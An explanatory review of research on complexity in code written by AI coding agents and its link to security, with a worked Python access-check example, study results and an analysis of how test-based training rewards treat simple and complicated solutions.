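# Complexity in AI-written code and its effect on software security

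## What coding agents do, and what "complex" and "secure" mean for code

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. A programmer types a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests", and gets back changed code. People who train or grade these agents need an easy way to tell good code from bad, so they usually run the code and check that it works. Critics argue that code can pass this check and still be more complicated than its task requires, which makes it harder to secure. Whether they are right depends partly on what "complex" and "secure" mean, and programmers use both words loosely.

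### The agent's loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, gives it tools, manages its memory and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model sends its final message.

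*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its agent, divides the same loop into gathering context, acting and verifying. When asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The agent uses each result to choose the next step.

According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary loop ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Test results inform that judgement. The loop doesn't require a check on how simple the resulting code is, although a user can ask for one.

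The model can also take in only so much text at once (its context window). When a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost. A new session starts without the earlier conversation. Even when the agent has access to a whole project, it works from the files it has opened and any notes that it or the user saved.

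### What a passing test shows

A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass shows that the code gave the right answer on that input, but whether it works on other inputs has to be inferred. Each test follows only one path through the code, so the more paths there are, the more has to be inferred. *A Complexity Measure* (McCabe, 1976) gives the example of a 50-line program made of 25 IF statements in a row. Each IF can go two ways, so the program has up to 2^25, or about 33.5 million, distinct paths.

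Some benchmarks grade with held-out tests, which the agent never sees. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that repeatedly extend their own programs. Hiding the tests stops an agent from writing code to fit them, but they still cover only a sample of possible inputs. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, pointed out in his talk *Simple Made Easy* (2011) that every bug found in the field has passed all the tests.

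Passing tests are weaker evidence that code is secure than that it works. An ordinary requirement is that something should happen, such as a document opening for its owner. A security rule is usually that something should never happen, whatever input the system receives, and an attacker can choose that input. Passing an ordinary set of tests therefore can't show that code keeps such a rule, although a single failing test can show that the code breaks it.

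### Quick is not the same as simple

Hickey distinguished "simple" from "easy", two words that programmers tend to use interchangeably. "Simple" comes from roots meaning one fold or one braid, and he called software simple when its parts are not interleaved, so that a person can think about one part without having to think about the others. He insisted that this property is objective, since anyone can look for the connections. He traced "easy", a little speculatively, to a word for lying near. An easy solution is close at hand, perhaps because the tool is already installed or the pattern is familiar, so what is easy for one programmer can be hard for another.

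The quick solution, the one that works soonest, is often the easy one. It may also be simple, and Hickey allowed that some simple tools are as convenient as complicated ones. He claimed that teams that pursue ease and ignore simplicity start fast and then slow down, as more of each round of work goes into redoing old work. He illustrated this with a graph that he told the audience he had made up from experience, so it is a practitioner's testimony and not a measurement.

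Some complexity is unavoidable. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential ones, which are inherent in the software, and accidental ones, which come from how people build it. Tax software has to contain the tax rules, but its programmers don't have to write instructions for moving bits between registers, because high-level programming languages handle that. Hickey calls avoidable complexity "incidental", meaning that it comes from the programmer's choice of tools rather than from what the user asked for.

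Critics of coding agents object to avoidable complexity, which no tool measures directly because doing so requires knowing how much complexity the program needed. Researchers instead measure total complexity and compare programs that do the same job. Brooks thought that most of the complexity remaining in software by 1986 was essential. He also described complexity that is neither clearly essential nor clearly avoidable, such as the complexity of conforming to other systems' arbitrary rules, which can't be removed by redesigning the program alone.

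### Ways to count complexity

The crudest measure of complexity is **lines of code**. Tools differ on whether to count blank lines and comments, but "source lines" normally excludes them. McCabe thought size was a poor guide to complexity because his 50-line program had millions of possible paths, yet would have met the length limits that companies such as IBM then set.

His alternative, **cyclomatic complexity**, measures branching. Draw a function as a graph in which each node is a stretch of code that runs straight through and each edge is a possible jump from one stretch to another. For a single function,

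complexity = edges − nodes + 2.

An if-else has four nodes (the test, the two branches and the point where they meet) and four edges, which gives 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. Straight-line code scores 1 however long it is. McCabe proved that for well-structured code the formula equals the number of decision points plus one. In practice he counted "if A and B" as two decisions, because it is shorthand for one "if" inside another. The score is the number of independent paths, a basic set from which every other path can be built. It grows far more slowly than the total number of paths, and the program with 25 IFs scores only 26.

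McCabe advised programmers to keep each function's cyclomatic complexity at 10 or below, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical". His evidence was modest. Members of one graphics project picked a set of its Fortran subroutines because they were troublesome, and the members' ranking of them by reliability closely matched the ranking by complexity.

**Cognitive complexity** is a newer score for how hard code is to follow. *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2021), a white paper from the code-analysis company SonarSource, compares a function that uses nested loops to add up prime numbers with one that turns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 into words. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but almost anyone would find the second easier to read. Campbell's score adds a point for each break in the top-to-bottom flow and another for each level of nesting around that break. A whole list of cases counts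 as one break, as does a run of identical "and"s. The prime-number function scores 7 and the number-to-word function scores 1. Campbell chose these rules to match programmers' intuitions rather than deriving them from a mathematical model.

Campbell also criticized the older measure for giving every function a score of at least 1, which makes an application's total rise with its number of functions. The total is also widely known to rise with the number of lines, so a large, simple program can have the same total as a small, tangled one.

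**Duplication** is the share of lines that repeat other lines in the same codebase, exactly or in structure. Brooks assumed that programmers who find two similar parts make them into one subroutine. If they don't, any later correction to the repeated code has to be made in every copy.

**Coupling** is the degree to which one part of a program depends on others, so that a change in one place can break something elsewhere. It comes closest to Hickey's braiding. *On the Relationship Between Software Complexity and Security* (Alenezi and Zarour, 2020) calls a related property, a high number of interconnected subsystems, "architectural complexity". Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity largely miss coupling because they measure the control flow inside functions.

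### What makes code insecure

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software break its security rules. This is close to one of the many definitions under *vulnerability* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An ordinary bug may crash a program or print the wrong date without giving anyone access they should not have.

Two public lists help researchers count vulnerabilities, and MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains how they relate. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists specific vulnerabilities in specific products. One type of mistake in CWE can be the root cause of many vulnerabilities in CVE. A flaw in a company's private code usually doesn't get a CVE number, so a count of CVEs leaves out much of the world's software.

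A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can send data in or get data out, such as login forms, file uploads and network ports. NIST's *attack surface* entry also includes points where an attacker can cause an effect on the system. Attack surface is separate from complexity, since a simple program can have more of these points than a complex one.

### One bug and two fixes

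Suppose a document-sharing service decides who may open a file with this invented Python function:

```python
def can_read(user, doc):
    return user.id == doc.owner or user.id in doc.readers
```

The owner can read the document, and so can anyone on its list of readers. But the service also suspends accounts, and the function never checks for that, so a suspended user can go on reading. Elsewhere in the code there is already a function `is_suspended(user)`, which looks the account up in a database and raises an error if the database does not answer. A programmer writes four checks, each with a different account, and hands the job to an agent:

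```python
def test_can_read():
    assert can_read(owner, doc)
    assert can_read(listed_reader, doc)
    assert not can_read(stranger, doc)
    assert not can_read(suspended_reader, doc)
```

Only the last check fails on the original code. Fix A adds one condition:

```python
def can_read(user, doc):
    if is_suspended(user):                                 # if: +1
        return False
    return user.id == doc.owner or user.id in doc.readers  # or: +1
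```

With two decision points, the cyclomatic complexity is 2 + 1 = 3. The graph has five nodes (the suspension test, the refusal, the owner test, the reader test and the exit) and six edges, which also gives 6 − 5 + 2 = 3.

Fix B builds a wrapper around the old rule, with a cache that remembers answers for five minutes, an exception handler and a fallback for when something goes wrong:

```python
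import time
_cache = {}

def can_read(user, doc):
    if user is None or doc is None:                  # if, or: +2
        return False
    key = (user.id, doc.id)
    entry = _cache.get(key)
    if entry and time.time() - entry[1] < 300:       # if, and: +2
        return entry[0]
    try:
        if is_suspended(user):                       # if: +1
            allowed = False
        else:
            allowed = user.id == doc.owner or user.id in doc.readers  # or: +1
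    except Exception:                                # except: +1
        allowed = True
    if len(_cache) > 10000:                          # if: +1
        _cache.clear()
    _cache[key] = (allowed, time.time())
    return allowed
```

Eight decision points give a complexity of 9, because the counting rules in *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual for the Python code-measuring tool Radon, add one to the total. Both fixes pass all four checks.

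| Version | Source lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity | Paths | Paths the checks run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fix A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fix B | 20 | 9 | 9 | 19 | 3 |

The checks run every path through Fix A and 3 of the 19 through Fix B, if an error in the `try` block counts as one path. One of the 16 they miss is the path taken when the accounts database fails to respond. When that happens, Fix A stops with an error and grants no access. Fix B sets `allowed = True`, even for suspended users and strangers, and keeps that result for five minutes. Anyone who can overload the accounts database can then read any document, which is worse than the original bug. Security engineers call this failing open, and MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* covers the wider family of errors under the heading "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions".

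The cache also lets a user who opens a document and is then suspended keep opening it until the stored answer expires. To fix this, whoever maintains the suspension code would have to know that `can_read` has a cache and make the code clear it. This dependency between the two pieces of code is called coupling, and none of the columns in the table measures it.

The suspension check is essential because the service's rules require it. The cache is probably incidental, though it might become essential if the accounts database were slow enough for users to complain.

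However, the example does not show a simple link between complexity and security. Replacing `allowed = True` with `allowed = False` would remove the failing-open flaw but leave the complexity at 9. The original function was the simplest of the three but was vulnerable, and making it secure required adding a decision. Fix B is also within McCabe's limit of 10, so a tool that enforces the limit would accept it.

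### The argument as a chain of claims

The case against agent-written code joins three claims, each of which can be true or false.

1. *Coding agents add complexity that the task does not require.* This fails if agents' code is about as simple as what competent programmers write for the same job. It could also hold for whole projects and fail for single functions.
2. *Added complexity causes vulnerabilities.* Brooks asserted as much in 1986, when he wrote that complex structure hides states nobody has pictured and that these become "security trapdoors". Alenezi and Zarour note that later studies disagree. Large programs have more complexity and also more flaws of every kind, so the two rise together even if neither causes the other, a problem known as the size confound.
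3. *This added complexity accounts for the vulnerabilities in AI-written code.* This can be false even if agents do add complexity and complexity does cause vulnerabilities. An agent that simply leaves out a check, as the author of the original `can_read` did, produces a vulnerability in two lines with nothing superfluous in them.

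## How complex AI-written code is compared with human code

Functions written by language models tend to be shorter and branch less than human-written ones. But open-source projects that adopt coding agents end up with more total complexity than similar projects that don't. Both findings can be true because a project can grow more complex by gaining many simple functions, but that explanation fits only part of the evidence.

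### Functions written from a short description

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared human and AI versions of 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C. The human versions came from public projects on GitHub. Three language models wrote the AI versions from each function's signature (its name and inputs) and docstring (a short description of the function). The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model, which was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C.

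| Language | Average lines, human | Average lines, AI | Average cyclomatic complexity, human | Average cyclomatic complexity, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Java | 14.1 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| C | 26.4 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

Improta and colleagues describe the AI functions as having roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of human functions. That is about right for the lines, but the AI functions' complexity averages 55% to 61% of the human level.

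The AI functions were shorter than the human ones but had about as many decision points per line. Subtracting 1 from each average complexity gives the average number of decision points. In Python, that works out to about 24 per hundred lines of human code and 22 for AI code. The figures are 19 and 16 in Java, and 19 and 20 in C.

Complexity also varied widely between models. In C, gpt-oss-20B's functions had an average complexity of 4.7, not far below the human average of 6.0, while DeepSeek-Coder's averaged 2.0.

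### Shorter because they do less?

A docstring leaves out much of what a function has to do. Docstrings in the Python and Java sets averaged about 25 tokens (words or pieces of words). The human author also knew the surrounding project, including what other code would pass in and what tended to go wrong. For example, a docstring for the invented `can_read` function from the previous section might say "Return whether the user may read the document". The two-line version that doesn't check for suspended accounts fits that description.

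Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, made this objection to an earlier, smaller version of the comparison, saying that a model that starts from a docstring arguably has a different task from the person who wrote the original.

Improta and colleagues attribute the smaller size of the AI-written code to what the models left out, such as error handling, edge cases, configuration logic and input checks. Most of the functions have no tests, so the researchers couldn't confirm this by running the code, and they don't know how many of the AI versions work.

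One of their results does suggest that some of the AI-written code is unfinished. In C, an automatic checker found 17,435 unused inputs in the human functions, 22,567 in gpt-oss-20B's, 52,932 in Qwen2.5-Coder's and 87,606 in DeepSeek-Coder's. A model that copies an input from the signature and never uses it has probably left out part of the function's code, though there can be good reasons for a function to ignore an input.

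The same omission undermines the models' results on the Maintainability Index, a score meant to show how easy code is to maintain. All the models beat the human programmers, but the index is calculated from length, cyclomatic complexity and the amount of vocabulary and symbols, so a function can score well by doing less.

Models can still write longer functions from short descriptions, though. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 of their tasks. Its functions were 98.7% as long as the human ones in Python, 94.9% in Java and 78.7% in C. The halving of length therefore seems characteristic of older and smaller models. However, the 600 tasks were unusual because the researchers picked them from those where the earlier models' code had drawn the most warnings.

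### Security findings in the same functions

Improta and colleagues ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for insecure patterns, on every function. This table gives the share of functions with at least one finding.

| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

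These are static analysis warnings, meaning possible flaws reported by a tool that reads code without running it. Some will be false alarms.

In Python and Java, the AI-written functions had more reported problems than the human-written ones, although they were about half as long. Much of the difference in Python came from command injection, where a program lets an attacker's text run as an operating-system command. Semgrep reported 2,243 cases in the human code, 13,419 in GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 10,908 in DeepSeek-Coder's. In Java, the most common problem was writing sensitive information to log files, which happened about eight times as often in DeepSeek-Coder's code as in human code.

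In C, by contrast, the human code had more of the most serious findings (13,565) than the code from DeepSeek-Coder (11,491), Qwen2.5-Coder (6,580) or gpt-oss-20B (5,941). Most of the difference came from buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The models produced fewer of these but more race conditions, flaws that depend on the timing of two operations.

The AI code in C looks safer than it was for two reasons. About 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder's outputs were empty or malformed, so Semgrep couldn't find flaws in them. The human functions were also more than twice as long, which gave them more room for flaws. Counting all findings, serious or not, the human code had roughly 8 per thousand lines and gpt-oss-20B's code had roughly 12.

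If complexity caused these findings, more complex functions should have more of them. Improta and colleagues checked this with rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two rankings of the same functions agree. In human-written Java, the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and the number of general defect warnings was about 0.49, but it fell to 0.13 after they adjusted for lines of code. For security findings, no measure of structure had an adjusted correlation stronger than 0.21 in any language or for any human or AI author.

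Confounding by size accounts for most of the raw link between complexity and defects in this data. The researchers studied each function separately, so the result can't rule out risks from the way functions depend on each other.

Claude Opus 4.8's code had at least one finding on 30.2% of the 600 tasks, compared with 22.7% for the human code. The gap was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline in C and not statistically significant in Java. Opus 4.8's Python functions were almost the same length as the human ones but less secure by this measure, which suggests that brevity wasn't the only reason the older models' code was less secure.

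### Functions that come out more complex

Some studies have found AI functions to be more complex than human ones. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on short Python problems. For the 164 problems in the HumanEval+ benchmark, they compared correct AI solutions with the benchmark's reference solutions. The AI solutions usually had fewer lines but slightly higher cyclomatic complexity. Claude 3's solutions had both fewer lines and lower complexity, probably because it called existing library functions where other models wrote out the logic.

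This comparison is much smaller than the one by Improta and colleagues, but it is fairer in one respect. Both solutions to a problem had to pass the same tests, so the AI code couldn't look simpler by leaving out tested behaviour. When AI and human code do the same job, the AI code no longer seems simpler, at least in Python. *PROBE* (2026), a later benchmark, has a similar split by language, with AI code simpler than the human reference solutions in every language except Python.

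Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) argue in *AI-Generated Smells* that stronger models write more bloated code. They gave five models 90 programming-contest problems and used a tool to flag overlong functions. The tool flagged 11 functions from Qwen3-Coder 480B, the largest model; 7 from the smaller Qwen3-Coder 30B; 5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro; none from Llama 3.3 70B; and 1 from the human solutions.

These numbers are small, and the comparison favours the humans, whose solutions were all known to be correct. The models got one attempt and couldn't test it. Many of the larger models' long functions were failed attempts at problems that no model solved, while the smaller models often wrote short, incorrect solutions. When Zhu and colleagues used a more detailed prompt that asked for good coding practice, the counts for the two strongest models rose to 13 and 8. But that prompt also told the models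 to put the core logic inside a single function, which makes long functions more likely.

Still, the result fits what happened with Claude Opus 4.8. Code written to handle hard cases is longer than code that leaves them out, so it is risky to assume that today's agents write functions as compact as GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

### What happens to projects that adopt an agent

In real projects, programmers often use an agent to make a series of changes to existing code rather than to write a single function. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined how projects changed over time after adopting Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The study matched 806 GitHub repositories (each containing a project's code and its history) that had added a Cursor settings file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar repositories that had not.

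Simply measuring the adopters before and after would be misleading, because active projects grow anyway. Comparing them with other projects afterwards would be misleading too, because the two groups may have differed from the start. **Difference-in-differences** deals with both problems by comparing the changes:

effect = (change in adopters) − (change in non-adopters).

Suppose an adopter's total complexity goes from 1,000 to 1,500 while a similar project's goes from 1,000 to 1,100. Researchers usually take logarithms to compare percentage growth and keep big projects from dominating. The effect is then ln(1,500/1,000) − ln(1,100/1,000) ≈ 0.31. Since e^0.31 is about 1.36, the adopter ended up 36% more complex than if it had grown like the similar project.

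This works only if the adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the non-adopters, which nobody can observe directly. He and colleagues made this assumption more plausible by choosing matches with the same main programming language and a similar history of activity, and by checking that the two groups had not been diverging before adoption.

Projects adopted Cursor in different months, so the calculation was more elaborate than in the example. Using only the months without Cursor, the researchers fitted a model of the form

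expected outcome = repository effect + month effect + effect of measured traits,

where the traits included lines of code, age and number of contributors. They used it to predict each adopter's later months as if it had never adopted, then averaged the gap between the real and predicted values.

Adopting Cursor raised total cognitive complexity by an estimated 41.6% and static analysis warnings by an estimated 30.3%. The estimated 7% rise in duplication was not statistically significant. The complexity figure is a total for the whole codebase, so it doesn't mean that the average function became 41.6% more complex.

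Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but this gain in speed was gone after two months, while the extra complexity and warnings remained. In a further analysis, He and colleagues found that projects added fewer lines in the month after their complexity rose. They put the drop at 64.5% for a doubling of complexity, though their coefficient of −0.718 implies only about 39% if both quantities are logarithms, as in their main analysis. They doubted that complexity alone had cancelled out the speed gain, because complexity would have had to roughly triple. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

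### How firm the project results are

In that further analysis, He and colleagues also tested whether complexity had risen only because the projects had more code. Size accounted for most of the variation, but adopting Cursor was still associated with an increase of about 9% in complexity. They take this as strong evidence that code written with Cursor is inherently more complex than human code.

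Code size explains only part of the fall from 41.6% to 9%, however. The main model already included lines of code. The later one also held the previous month's complexity constant, so its 9% leaves out any complexity Cursor had added in earlier months.

A more serious doubt comes from the appendix, where He and colleagues repeated the main analysis with two other statistical methods. One put the rise in complexity at 26%, but it can give biased results when projects adopt at different times. The other, which estimates the effect separately for each month's group of adopters, gave a 4% fall that was not statistically significant. The researchers note that many of these groups were small, which makes the estimate noisy. But its standard error implies a 95% range of about −23% to +20%, which excludes the main estimate of 41.6%, so noise alone is a poor explanation for the difference. The researchers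 advise caution about the quality results.

Both sides of the comparison may also mix AI and human code. Developers in the matched projects may have used ChatGPT or early versions of GitHub Copilot without leaving a trace, and some contributors to the adopting projects may not have used Cursor. The rise in complexity was larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings had also made at least 80% of the commits (saved sets of changes), as would be expected if Cursor caused it.

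### Autonomous agents

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, three of the same researchers (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) then studied agents that work more independently, such as OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Devin. They dated adoption from the first pull request (a proposed set of changes) by an agent in each project. They separated 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI code editor from 117 that had already been using one.

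| Change after adoption | Cursor (He and colleagues) | Agent, no earlier AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agent after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Total cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

\* Not statistically significant.

The study's headline figure of a 39% rise in complexity is the midpoint of the 35% and 43% in the table. In the projects that already had an AI editor, complexity rose without any increase in the number of lines added. If that result is right, more new code can't be the only cause. But the study had only 73 matched projects to compare these projects with, and their complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so some of the rise may have had nothing to do with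 the agent.

The averages also cover very different projects. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data by whether each project stored files of instructions or settings for AI tools alongside its code. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and by 27% in those with them. The files may not have caused the difference, since careful teams may be more likely both to write them and to keep their code simple.

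The choice of agent may also matter. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests and found that developers later undid 6.1% of those by Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, compared with 11.5% of those by humans. These rates measure whether changes lasted, not how complex they were, but they show that a single figure for "AI code" can hide large differences between agents.

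Unlike some other project studies, *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no fall in code quality when open-source projects adopted AI. It also found no lasting gain in productivity. Adoption was associated with short-term changes, such as a larger share of bug fixes and slower handling of reported issues.

### Can many simple pieces make a complex whole?

An obvious explanation for why the two bodies of research differ is that agents write many simple functions. Suppose a project has 100 functions, each with a cognitive complexity of 4, for a total of 400. An agent adds 60 functions that score 2 each. The total rises by 30% to 520, while the average falls from 4 to 3.25. Researchers comparing functions would find the agent's code simpler, while those measuring the whole project would find that it had become more complex.

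There is good evidence that code volume grows with the use of coding agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a large study of GitHub, found that commits made with coding agents were larger than those by humans alone. Agarwal and colleagues found a 77% rise in lines added in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool. In further analysis by He and colleagues, codebase size was the main influence on total complexity.

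Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, found that average complexity per function rises after a project adopts an agent. If agents only added simple code, the average should fall, as it does in the example. The researchers identified 1,888 projects that had adopted an agent and based their main analysis on the 603 with a usable record from before adoption. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that cognitive complexity per function rose by about 11% in Python and that cyclomatic complexity per function rose by 3% to 4% across all languages.

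The 11% increase needn't conflict with the 41.6% that He and colleagues found, because the first is for the average function and the second is for the whole project. A project with both increases would have about 28% more functions (1.416 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 1.28), and the average function would be slightly more complex. This is only a rough illustration, because the studies used different projects and models, but it suggests that most of the growth comes from more code and a smaller part from functions that are harder to follow.

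Xu and colleagues examined whether the added complexity was driving away newcomers, on whom open-source projects depend. They found no significant decline in how many arrived and no change in how many stayed. An increase this small may not put people off, at least in established projects.

Models write simple functions on request, but functions in projects become more complex. One likely reason is that agents spend much of their time changing existing functions, and each new condition makes a function a little more complex, as even the short fix to `can_read` did. A study in which models write every function from scratch can't detect this. *SlopCodeBench* tests it more directly by having agents extend their own programs repeatedly and comparing the results with human repositories. Another possible reason is that newer models write longer functions than the models Improta and colleagues mainly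 studied.

Adding up function scores still leaves out coupling, the connections between parts of a program. The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of parts, from 45 pairs among ten parts to 190 among twenty. Well-designed software uses only a few of them. Whether agents keep the number down has to be measured separately from how simple each function is.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a team of agents build five applications, such as a Pac-Man game and an online bookshop, each at four levels of detail. The agents divided the code into separate files as instructed, but they often scattered related behaviour across those files, a pattern the researchers call a "modular mirage". The number of design problems was strongly correlated with the number of lines of code (rank correlation 0.94).

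However, the number of problems would be expected to rise with the amount of code. The experiment shows that agents can produce tangled programs out of tidy-looking files, but it included no human-built versions, so it doesn't show that agents do this more than people.

The project studies don't show how much of the added complexity was avoidable. He et al. and Agarwal et al. counted commits and lines, not features. If projects that used agents also added more features, some of their extra complexity was necessary. The rise in complexity per function is better evidence of avoidable complexity, because adding features doesn't have to make each function harder to follow. But that rise could also come from error handling and security checks that the code needed.

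## Why rewarding passed tests does not favour simple code

If coding agents add complexity that their tasks don't require, their training may be one cause. Developers often train models by rewarding code that passes tests, so a simple solution and a complicated one get the same reward if both pass. It is much less clear whether this training also pushes models towards complicated code.

### How a model learns from tests

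A language model first learns to write code by predicting text, much of it written by people. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, gets a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 50 papers and found that the main reward for writing programs and fixing reported issues comes from running the code. Other signals, such as similarity to a reference solution, usually supplement it. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also calls correct execution the dominant reward in recent practice.

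One round of a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), goes like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same task. They differ because it chooses each piece of text partly at random.
2. A separate program runs every solution against the tests.
3. Each solution gets a reward, such as 1 for passing every test and 0 for failing any.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

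For an agent, a "solution" is a whole session of reading files, running commands and editing code. Together AI describes a typical rule for the openly published agent DeepSWE, which earns a positive reward if it submits a final answer that passes all the tests.

The size of the adjustment depends on each solution's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how far the group's rewards spread around their mean. Dividing by it puts tasks with widely and narrowly spread rewards on the same scale.

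### Two fixes with the same score

Suppose a model in training gets the `can_read` task from the first section and writes four solutions. The first two are Fix A, which adds one condition, and Fix B, which adds a cache and an exception handler. The third leaves the function unchanged, so suspended users can still read documents. The fourth lets only the owner read, so it wrongly refuses people on the document's list of readers.

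The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The right-hand half of the table shows what happens if passing code loses 0.02 for each unit of cyclomatic complexity.

| Solution | Complexity | Reward, tests only | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix A | 3 | 1 | +1 | 0.94 | +1.13 |
| Fix B | 9 | 1 | +1 | 0.82 | +0.86 |
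| Unchanged | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Owner only | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.00 |

When the reward depends only on passing tests, training reinforces both fixes equally, even though Fix B is three times as complex and lets strangers in when the accounts database fails.

The two fixes earn equal advantages, but the model may not write them equally often. If it already writes fixes like B three times as often as fixes like A, fixes like B will appear in three times as many samples and get three times as many upward adjustments. A reward for passing tests therefore does not correct a tendency to write complicated code, and may strengthen it.

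With the penalty, Fix A gets a somewhat larger boost than Fix B. The difference is still small compared with the gap between passing and failing, so the model would mainly learn to pass the tests.

The penalty matters more when every solution passes. Under a tests-only reward, four passing solutions all score 1, which is also the mean, so their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If two of the four resemble Fix A and two resemble Fix B, the penalty makes the rewards 0.94, 0.94, 0.82 and 0.82, and the advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the model less likely to write the complicated fix, even though that fix passes the tests.

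Groups with identical rewards are common. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Meta researchers, reports that ordinary pass/fail training of one small model had to skip 25% of its batches for this reason, usually because every attempt had failed. With a larger model, many groups instead contained only passing solutions. As models improve, they therefore learn less from a tests-only reward on easy tasks, where they could be learning which of several working solutions is best.

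The strength of a penalty's effect also depends on whether the method divides by the standard deviation. Chambon and colleagues subtract the mean but skip this division, partly because it would magnify small random differences in their measurements. Without the division, the advantages in the all-passing example would be only ±0.06.

### What happened when the reward included running speed

Chambon and colleagues wanted models to write programs that run quickly, so they trained them on programming-contest problems in Python and compared their solutions with human ones. The experiment is a useful parallel because a pass/fail reward mostly leaves out running speed, as it does simplicity. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model. "Solved and fast" means that the code was correct and ranked in the faster half of human solutions.

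| Reward | Solved, step 1,000 | Solved, step 10,000 | Solved and fast, step 1,000 | Solved and fast, step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 49.2% | 54.8% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Tests and speed | 46.1% | 55.7% | 23.4% | 39.6% |

The tests-only reward made the model better at solving problems but no better at writing fast solutions. When the reward also required speed, the share of fast solutions rose by 16 percentage points with no loss of correctness. Better tests explain part of the difference between the two rows, because a pass/fail reward based on the study's own larger set of tests reached 28.7%.

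On a second benchmark, the speed-trained models also tended to remove class wrappers, method dispatch (code that routes a call to the right function) and interface structure that the program itself didn't use. All of these slow a program down slightly, but the benchmark's testing software relied on some of them. Removing structure can therefore make code less useful to the software around it.

This is fairly weak evidence that rewards can shape the form of code as well as whether it works. Chambon and colleagues report the behaviour as an unexpected side effect and don't say how often it occurred. They also say it might not happen elsewhere, because the training problems accepted stripped-down programs and the Qwen models had not gone through a stage of training on following instructions. The result also doesn't show that a tests-only reward adds structure.

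The same experiments show why developers can't just replace a reward for correctness with a reward for another quality. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded speed alone, a smaller model solved none of the problems. When they added the speed score to the correctness score, so that fast but wrong code still earned some reward, it solved 35.8%, compared with 46.2% when only code that was both correct and fast earned the reward. A reward for simplicity would also need to depend on correctness, because otherwise a program that does nothing would score highest.

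### Indifference is different from pressure

A reward that doesn't depend on complexity doesn't necessarily increase it. Models would keep roughly the coding habits they had before, unless something else pushed them towards complexity. Those habits may not be bad, since Improta and colleagues found that older models wrote functions about half as long as human ones.

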